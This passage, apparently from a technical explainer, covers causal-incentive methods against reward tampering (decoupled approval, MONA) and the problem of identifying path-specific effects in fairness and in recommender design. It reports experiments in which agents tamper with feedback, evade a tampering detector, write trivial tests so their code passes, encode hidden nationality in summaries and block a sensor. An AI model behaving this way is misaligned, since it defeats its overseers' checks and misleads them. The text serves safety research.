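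A more practical proposal, from Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs. This removes the direct arrow from observations to reward, so observations affect the reward only through those beliefs. An agent that has put a fake diamond on its lens may still need to keep track of the real ones to predict what it will see if the lens becomes clear again. The agent might still gain by altering the model that produces its beliefs, but planning as if the current model would stay in use removes this incentive too.

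The remaining difficulty is reading the beliefs, since the reward function has to identify which parts of the agent's internal state represent real diamonds. An agent can still earn undeserved reward by entering states that the function misinterprets. The agent also needs observations that sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task, or it may never form the necessary beliefs.

### Separating the action from its evaluation

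Supervisors can also give feedback on individual actions, taking long-term consequences into account, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. But an action can raise its own score if it changes how the supervisor's approval reaches the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes sampling two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to evaluate the action the agent asked about.

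Suppose an agent can do useful work, which the supervisor rates 2, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent always asks the supervisor to rate the action it carries out, it receives 2 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so training reinforces pressing the button.

Now suppose the agent chooses the two actions separately and presses the button half the time. This adds 5 to every rating on average, so asking about work averages 7 and asking about the button averages 5. Because pressing the button raises both averages equally, asking about work still leads by 2, as it does in the supervisor's true ratings.

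Decoupled approval removes the causal arrow from an action to the corruption of its own rating. The policy's other choices can still corrupt that rating, so the baseline is the agent's own policy, as in Taylor's proposal for the shutdown button. Uesato and colleagues prove that training moves the policy in the right direction on average if tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating, but they consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuading supervisors is good, which would raise the rating of persuasion in particular and restore the incentive to tamper.

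Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks in this world encodes the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

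They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which directly increase the probability of actions that receive good feedback.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Training on true rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
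| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval. An agent trained on the approval of its own actions did not seek out the blocks, but it tampered with them when it found them while collecting apples. Decoupling the two actions roughly halved the remaining tampering with Q-learning. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as the agent that received true rewards and had no incentive to move the blocks.

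Catching and punishing tampering may not be enough to stop it. The tampering detector caught all tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate ordinary agent. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty eventually learned to move the blocks gradually, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval did not depend on recognising tampering, and the simulated supervisor never gave lower ratings for tampering.

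That supervisor was unusually good, though, because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions the agent never took. Training also took about 100 million steps, too many for people to give feedback on.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in working only with diagrams. Q-learning needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that knowing an agent's feedback isn't enough to work out what its learning algorithm will optimise.

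### MONA: optimising one step at a time

MONA is similar to decoupled approval, but the agent receives feedback on the action it carries out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A MONA agent maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r^A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can therefore learn to make useful preparations if the overseer recognises their value. Later rewards do not affect the score of the earlier action.

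*MONA* uses the path test in Theorem 3.1 to show that a MONA agent can still have an instrumental control incentive on the immediate reward, the overseer's approval and the state its action produces, but not on later states or rewards.

The arrow from the action to the overseer's current approval remains, so the agent may still gain by making a bad action look good. But it does not gain by weakening the overseer now to win undeserved approval later. Such a plan is an example of multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several undesirable steps that would not have earned it separately.

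### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same feedback in each setting, but only ordinary training gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement.

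The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a program that passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

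The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Another model penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct label perfectly and cash flow (income minus expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

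The ordinary agent exceeded this average without triggering the penalty, while the MONA agent roughly matched it. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA agent's decisions stayed the same, but the ordinary agent's changed because it had passed nationality on through its summary.

This is the kind of test fairness researchers use for a direct effect. It is unusually clean because nationality influenced nothing else in the invented applications. In the causal graph, nationality could affect the decision only through the summary. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for conveying nationality in the summary, because an informative summary led to better-scoring decisions. With MONA, the agent's reward for the summary did not depend on the later decision, so it had no incentive to include hidden information.

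The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They think Gemini already tended to leave nationality out before training. The MONA agent's neutral summaries may therefore be partly due to the model it started from, as well as to the missing incentive.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering. The agent could tamper with this sensor by blocking the camera with one box, and then push both boxes into the hole.

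A MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera. The simulated overseer was very favourable to MONA because its forecasts came from a policy that already behaved correctly. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, they found planning lengths at which the agent performed well and never blocked the camera.

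They also started one version from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained this behaviour away. This supports the argument about incentives, because failure to discover the behaviour cannot explain why an agent that started with it stopped.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Human forecasts are expensive and sometimes wrong, but replacing them with real results made nationality affect decisions again in the loan experiment. For each summary, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The copy was not learning, but the agent learned to write summaries that influenced it.

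In the causal graph, this change restores a path from the summary through the later decision to the approval. *MONA* therefore recommends that the overseer judge whether an action seems useful without seeing its actual consequences. At the other extreme, watching the whole episode and basing approval on the total reward would amount to ordinary training.

Consulting better forecasters can cause a similar problem. An overseer might set up a prediction market where people bet on how well each loan summary will perform. Traders who noticed information about nationality hidden in a summary would bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. A forecast is safe only if it reflects what the overseer would want as well as what will earn a reward.

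### Reward hacking within a single step

MONA does not prevent an agent from cheating within one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. A chatbot can also earn a good rating with a single flattering reply. *MONA* suggests making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This may be difficult with a very capable agent, which could do serious damage in one step.

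Within a step, much depends on the quality of the reward, and causal reward models, which researchers developed in 2025 and 2026, address one weakness in it. If raters prefer longer answers, a reward model trained on their choices may reward length for its own sake. A causal reward model is designed to remove the influence of such spurious features while keeping the influence of the answer's quality. This cuts the arrow from length to reward but leaves the path from the agent's answer through the rater to the reward, so the agent may still gain by influencing the people whose judgements train the model.

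MONA and causal reward models therefore solve different problems. A reward model that ignores length could still reward an agent for weakening its own tests, and a MONA agent would still write overly long answers if its reward favoured length. Developers could use both, although neither would remove the incentive to mislead an overseer within a single step.

### The cost in capability

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good plans that its overseer does not understand. How much reward the agent misses as a result depends on the overseer's forecasts. *MONA* proves that if each forecast equals the reward an expert could still earn after the agent's action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert, and it can earn more by choosing a better action at each step. If the forecasts reflect the best possible policy, the agent's policy will also be optimal.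 But an overseer who could provide such forecasts would already be able to evaluate every good plan.

As a compromise, developers can let the agent optimise over several steps, which usually improves its performance but gives it more opportunity for reward hacking. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead may carry out a harmful sequence of actions if each step is attractive in itself. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a sequence but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry one out.

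In 2025, *MONA* advised against using the method on existing systems, because they could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. It warned that this would change as systems became more capable, because developers would be unable to detect or correct some important kinds of reward hacking. The case for the method is also stronger when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, since ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor.

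## What depends on having the right causal graph

Every method described so far starts from a causal graph that someone drew, and most also need estimates of the effects along its paths. Even when the graph is correct, those effects may not be identifiable from the available data. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) sort causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. We can answer questions about seeing from records and questions about doing from experiments, while questions about imagining concern counterfactuals.

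Path-specific effects belong to the third level because their nested counterfactuals combine two settings of the same cause. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) point out in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* that the do-calculus, a standard set of rules for deriving the results of interventions from observed data, does not apply to complex nested counterfactuals.

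### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues show that whether a path-specific effect can be computed from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph depends on whether the graph contains a recanting witness. This is a variable R, other than the cause, that lies on a path the modeller has chosen from the cause to the outcome and also has an unchosen path to the outcome. R then has to pass on its new value along the chosen path and its old value along the other, like a witness who changes their story.

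If there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments determines the effect. If there is none, and the random terms are independent of one another, experiments do determine it. (Farquhar and colleagues restate this theorem with an extra "no" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly.)

In the AZT example, the researcher wanted to know the drug's effect on survival if patients took antibiotics as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here because the calculation requires two different values for it. Pneumonia harms patients directly, and that path uses its value with AZT. It also determines who takes antibiotics, and that path uses the value it would have had without AZT. The same question can be answered for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation uses only the value they would have had without AZT.

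Both cases occur in the linear model from the earlier sections, where A influences M, W and Y. If every path is unfair except A → W → Y, the modeller blocks only the arrow from A to W, and no variable has to take two values. If only the path A → M → W → Y is unfair, M has to take its new value for W and its old value for Y. A lender who considers part of what M transmits fair therefore faces a harder question than one who considers all of it unfair.

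Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for the path-specific effect. In a medical version of the models, a treatment influences whether patients have an infection, and doctors give a medicine to everyone who is infected. The infection always causes nausea, and so does the medicine. Patients with neither have nausea half the time. There are three equally common types of patient.

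| Type of patient | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | infected only if treated | infected either way |
| Second | infected only if untreated | infected only if untreated |
| Third | infected only if untreated | never infected |

In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients are infected. No experiment can distinguish the models, because we can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Now suppose the treatment affected nausea only by changing who gets the medicine, while each patient's infection status stayed as it would be without treatment. In model 1 everyone would feel sick, because each patient is infected either with treatment or without it, but not both. In model 2 the third type would have neither the infection nor the medicine, so only five sixths of patients would feel sick.

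Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. If treatment shifts everyone's value by the same amount, we can calculate a person's value in one situation from their value in the other, which the experiments alone don't let us do. This is why multiplying coefficients worked in the earlier examples, even for the path on which M took two values.

### Why agents that plan ahead are affected

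Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid when an agent's actions have consequences over several steps. Suppose a recommender shows an entertaining post, and the user starts to visit more often. The designer treats visits as robust and is willing to let the recommender increase them. But frequent visitors see more posts, which changes their opinions. To score the post, the designer has to use the actual number of visits to calculate later clicks, but the number of visits under the default post to calculate later opinions.

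In Farquhar and colleagues' general graph, the recanting witness is the robust state just after the agent's action, so experiments alone cannot determine a path-specific score beyond a single step. The problem would remain even if visits had no direct influence on opinions, because the recommender's next choice depends on how the user has responded so far. That choice affects both later visits, which the score should count, and later opinions, which it should not, so the choice is itself a recanting witness.

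### An assumption that spans two worlds

Without a recanting witness, the natural direct effect has a simple formula. The part that needs calculating is the average outcome with the cause at its new value a₁ and the intermediate variable M as it would have been under a₀:

average Y(a₁, M(a₀)) = Σ (average Y among cases with A = a₁ and M = m) × P(M = m among cases with A = a₀)

where the sum runs over all values m. Everything on the right is in the data. But the formula holds only if the value M would have under a₀ is independent of how the same person's outcome would respond to m under a₁. Statisticians call this cross-world independence, because it links two situations that never occur together.

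Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, trace this assumption to Pearl's structural causal models, where it follows from the independence of the random terms. Weaker causal models with the same graph don't make the assumption, but they predict the results of every experiment equally well. Someone who wrongly makes the assumption will therefore calculate the wrong effect, and no experiment on the variables in the graph will reveal the mistake.

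*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes how this could happen in practice. Ivermectin treats river blindness, a parasitic disease, but in some patients it causes an immune reaction that damages their sight. One group joins a trial that assigns the drug at random and gives everyone access to a clinic that can treat the reaction. A second group has no clinic, and its members decide for themselves whether to buy the drug from a shop. The question is how much the clinic would help if people took the drug as the second group does.

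In this invented example, half the population readily accepts medical care. In the second group, these people all take the drug and nobody else does. In the trial, everyone takes what they are assigned, but only those same people use the clinic.

| Situation | Poor vision, willing half | Poor vision, unwilling half |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and clinic | 0% | 40% |
| Drug, no clinic | 40% | 40% |
| No drug | 30% | 30% |

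Half of the trial's second group took the drug. In the trial, 20% of people who took the drug had poor vision, compared with 30% of those who did not, so the formula predicts that 25% of the second group would have poor vision with a clinic. The right answer is 15%, because the people who take the drug are the same people who would use the clinic. Without a clinic the figure is 35%, so the clinic reduces poor vision by 20 percentage points, but the formula gives a reduction of only 10.

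Researchers who suspected a problem could assign both the clinic and the drug at random, but they would get the same results as in the original data: 20% and 30% with a clinic, and 40% and 30% without one. Willingness affects who takes the drug in one group and who benefits from the clinic in the other, so it never distorts the results within either group. The simple three-variable graph correctly predicts the result of every experiment but gives the wrong natural direct effect. Robins and colleagues observe that one can't say whether the graph is "true" in such a case without saying which independence assumptions come with it.

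A fairness audit could go wrong in the same way. Self-confidence might help men obtain qualifications and have no effect on women's qualifications, but strongly affect how interviewers judge women. The calculated direct effect of gender could then be wrong even though neither group's data showed any sign of confounding.

Robins and colleagues also give bounds that need no cross-world assumption. For the invented numbers, the bounds range from a reduction of 35 percentage points to an increase of 15, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the clinic helps. The bounds can be much narrower with other data. Robins and Richardson concede that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp in practice than in theory, because many experiments that are possible in principle would be unethical or infeasible, and even a feasible one rests on assumptions.

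### Splitting the cause

Sometimes researchers can replace the imaginary situation with a real one. Robins and colleagues give the example of smoking, which may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure and in other ways. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the other components of a cigarette do not affect blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers can estimate this effect from data on ordinary smokers and people who have quit, and can test the estimate in a trial once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale.

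Researchers have to know what the components are before they can run the trial, so they have to say which mechanism they would disable. The counterpart of a recanting witness here is a third variable that nicotine and the other components both influence on the way to heart attacks. If there is one, the old data can't predict the trial's result, but researchers can still run the trial.

Experiments that vary the names on job applications split a cause in a similar way, since they change the race an employer perceives without changing the applicant's history. Decoupled approval does this for agents by using two real actions, one for the agent to carry out and one for the supervisor to rate, so nobody has to calculate a nested counterfactual. No comparable split exists for a post that both earns a click and changes the reader's mind.

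### What a simulator changes

For such posts, a designer can run a simulator with the default action and record how the user's opinions develop. They then run it again with the proposed action and the same random numbers, replacing the simulated opinions with the recorded ones. A recanting witness doesn't prevent this calculation, because each of its two values comes from a separate run. Farquhar and colleagues say that path-specific objectives are identifiable in simulation, where designers can assume the necessary independence.

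The simulator gives a definite score, but that score may be wrong for real users. Someone could build a simulator of the infected patients using either model 1 or model 2, and it would reproduce every experimental result. The path-specific effect would then depend on a choice that the data had not settled. A designer who trains on simulated users should at least try several simulators that fit the experiments equally well, and check whether the same actions score highest in each.

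### A common cause missing from the graph

So far the graph has been correct for the experiments one could run. A graph that leaves out a common cause can mislead a fairness audit even when every equation is linear. Suppose A is 1 for members of a favoured group, H is their parents' wealth, M is their savings and Y is a lender's score, with

M = 2A + H

Y = 2A + M + H

H enters the score because the lender's software uses parents' addresses, but the auditor knows nothing about H. Since H equals M − 2A, the score is always 2M, and regressing the score on group and savings gives a direct effect of zero for group, even though the software gives the favoured group 2 points directly. The auditor gets the total effect right, at 4 points, but attributes all of it to savings.

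Sensitivity analysis measures how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the score contains cH, where c is unknown. The same data then imply the following effects.

| Assumed strength of the hidden influence, c | Direct effect of group | Effect through savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

An auditor who regards the path through savings as fair can say that the lender passes only if parents' wealth does not affect the score through any other path. This is more useful than reporting only an effect of zero, because the lender can respond by disclosing what information the software uses.

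Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a sensitivity analysis for counterfactually fair predictors. They model each variable as a function of its causes plus a random term, and let the random terms of different variables be correlated, as they would be if the variables shared a hidden cause. Given a limit on the correlation, their procedure finds how far the predictions could move from those of the model without confounding. The data can't establish that limit, so whoever uses the procedure has to justify it on other grounds.

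Bounds serve a related purpose when the graph is right but the effect is not identifiable. *PC-Fairness*, by Wu and colleagues, classifies people by how each variable would respond to its causes, much like the three types of patient above. It then finds the smallest and largest unfair effects possible under any mixture of types that reproduces the data. In the infection example, the share of patients who would feel sick could be anything from five sixths to 1, and the two models give the extremes. If all the possible effects lie within a regulator's tolerance, the regulator can approve the predictor without knowing which is correct. If only some do, the regulator has to decide, without help from the calculation, who bears the burden of the uncertainty.

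### Learning the graph from data

Modellers who doubt their own graph might hope to learn it from data. Causal discovery algorithms do this by searching for graphs that fit the statistical patterns among the variables, but several graphs can fit the same patterns equally well. The model from the earlier sections has the equations

M = 2A + e_M

W = A + M + e_W

Y = 3A + M + 2W

Let the random terms be independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If we reverse the arrow between M and W, the equations

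W = 3A + e₁

M = 0.5A + 0.5W + e₂

with suitable normal random terms and the same equation for Y, produce exactly the same distribution of all four variables. No quantity of records can favour one graph over the other.

As before, the direct path and every path through M are unfair. In the original graph, they account for 9 of the total effect of 11. In the reversed graph, A raises W by 3, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 to Y along the fair path, so only 5 of the 11 is unfair. If M describes someone's neighbourhood and W their job, choosing between the graphs means deciding whether people's neighbourhoods influence their jobs or their jobs influence where they live. A modeller could try to find out which came first in people's lives, but often each influences the other over time. A graph without cycles then needs separate variables for each period.

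In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022) compared causal discovery algorithms on synthetic data and standard fairness datasets. The algorithms produced different graphs, and even slight differences between graphs could change the conclusion about discrimination. An organisation that could see the results before choosing an algorithm would therefore have considerable freedom to select the conclusion it preferred.

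The algorithms also need a list of variables to start from. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing these variables is part of the difficulty, since it is often unclear how to divide up the real world. "Opinion", for example, might be one variable or hundreds. Everitt and colleagues add that it is hard to represent relationships that change over time in causal diagrams. The link between what people believe and what they click is surely one of these.

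### The same data with different incentives

An agent's incentives can also differ between diagrams that fit the same data. In the recommender example, users click neutral posts with probability 0.5 and provocative posts with probability 0.8, but no one in the records saw provocative posts and kept their old opinion.

Two diagrams fit these records. In the first, posts influence opinion, and both posts and opinion influence clicks. Provocative posts would earn only 0.4 clicks if the user's opinion stayed the same. In the second, opinion has no arrow to clicks, and provocative posts earn 0.8 clicks whatever the user thinks. Both diagrams predict the same probability for every combination of posts, opinions and clicks, whatever policy the recommender follows. Only the first gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

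Showing the posts to randomly chosen users would not distinguish the two diagrams, because both predict the same result. The company would have to change opinions without changing the posts, or find users whose opinions the posts do not affect, who may also be unusual in other ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every arrow in a causal influence diagram to represent real causal influence, a stronger condition than earlier kinds of influence diagram had to meet. A diagram that correctly summarises only correlations can misrepresent what an agent gains by acting.

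### An overlooked arrow

Suppose the company has the first diagram and trains its recommender on clicks predicted from each user's original opinion, so the recommender shows neutral posts. The company then adds watch time to the reward. Watch time adds 0.3 for a user who still has their original opinion and 0.6 for a user whose opinion has changed, whichever posts they see. The designer doesn't realise that opinion affects watch time and uses the measured watch time in the reward.

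| What the designer calculates from the original opinion | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| clicks only | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| clicks and watch time | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

If only the click part of the reward uses the original opinion, provocative posts score 1.0 and neutral posts score 0.8. The recommender again gains by changing opinions, and the designer's diagram still has no path that would explain the gain. Using the original opinion for both parts of the reward removes the gain, and neutral posts then score higher, at 0.8 to 0.7.

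The mistake is easy to make because the click model works as intended, so a company that checked only that model would find nothing wrong. It would do better to check whether each term in the reward is a prediction from the protected value or a measurement taken after the user has seen the posts. Any such measurement can restore the incentive unless the designer has good reason to think that the user's opinion does not affect the measurement. The designer therefore needs to recheck the diagram whenever a term is added to the reward, such as a bonus for comments or subscriptions.

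### Errors in the numbers and errors in the paths

Leaving a path out of the causal graph does much more damage to a path-specific objective than misestimating a value. If a company misjudges a user's original opinion, the recommender still has no incentive to change the user's opinion, because the score uses the same wrong estimate whatever the recommender shows.

The user may be no better off, though. Suppose the company wrongly believes that the user already holds the changed opinion, and that neutral posts would earn 0.7 from such a person. Provocative posts then score 0.8, so the recommender shows them, and the user's opinion changes. The recommender gains nothing from the change, so it has no incentive to look for posts that change opinions more effectively. Removing that incentive is useful when a capable system can search through many ways of influencing people, but for this user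 the result is the same as under ordinary training. Even with a correct graph and accurate numbers, such side effects can still occur if the protected state is unstable.

In fairness applications, both kinds of error leave bias in the decision. Take the applicant from the section on building predictors, with A = 1, M = 3 and W = 5, whose correct prediction was 7 after removing the unfair effect. Suppose a lender estimates that A raises M by 1.5 when it really raises it by 2. The lender subtracts too little from M, and so too little from W, and predicts 8.5. Now suppose the lender estimates that effect correctly but overlooks the arrow from M to W. It corrects M to 1 but leaves W at 5, because it thinks W reflects only the fair influence of A. Its prediction is 0 + 1 + 10 = 11, so 4 points of unfair influence remain.

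More data would help with the first error but not with the second. The two applications differ because the lender wants to give this applicant the right prediction, so any error in it affects the applicant. The designer of the recommender wants the score to be independent of the agent's influence on opinion, and using any fixed opinion achieves that, even if it is inaccurate. To get a similar guarantee, the lender would have to predict only from variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence.

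### The designer's graph and the agent's

Farquhar and colleagues infer an agent's incentives from the graph under which training makes it optimal, so the designer's drawing does not determine what the agent will try to do. In the watch-time example, that graph contains the path through opinion because the measured watch time includes the path's effect. The recommender doesn't need a model of the path. It tries both kinds of post, receives a reward of 0.8 for one and 1.0 for the other, and shows more of the second.

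If every score comes from the designer's simulator, the agent cannot gain reward during training through an arrow that the simulator lacks. Its incentives then match the designer's graph, even if that graph is wrong. This protection weakens once the agent learns from real users or plans with a model it has learned from real data. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the environment's true mechanisms from the causal diagram that represents an agent's knowledge of them, and note that most of the literature implicitly assumes that the two match. For safety, a mismatch between the agent's model and the designer's may matter just as much.

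Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give a reason to expect such a mismatch as agents improve. They prove that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model becomes exact as the agent approaches optimal performance. An adaptable agent will therefore tend to learn the true graph, including arrows the designer left out. However, the theorem only covers tasks in which the agent's decision affects its reward directly, and not by changing other variables that the reward depends on. It therefore applies to a weather forecaster but not to a recommender that changes users' opinions.

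*General Agents Contain World Models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must contain an accurate model of how its actions change the environment, and that an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model, which is consistent with the argument for training methods such as MONA. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, so it does not cover recommender systems, which cannot see everything their users think.

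The two theorems suggest that designers should not count on an agent's ignorance to protect a path they have overlooked, though neither implies that a capable agent will manipulate anyone. They also suggest that a designer could try to recover a capable agent's model of its users and check it for arrows missing from the designer's own diagram. Nobody has shown that this works for a system as large as a commercial recommender.

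The agent also has an easier task than the designer. To exploit the path through watch time, the agent only needs to know what happens when it shows each kind of post, which it can learn by trial and error. To calculate an accurate path-specific score, the designer needs to know how long a user would have watched provocative posts if those posts had not changed the user's opinion. In the hierarchy described by Bareinboim and colleagues, the agent needs knowledge at the level of "doing", while the designer needs knowledge at the level of "imagining".
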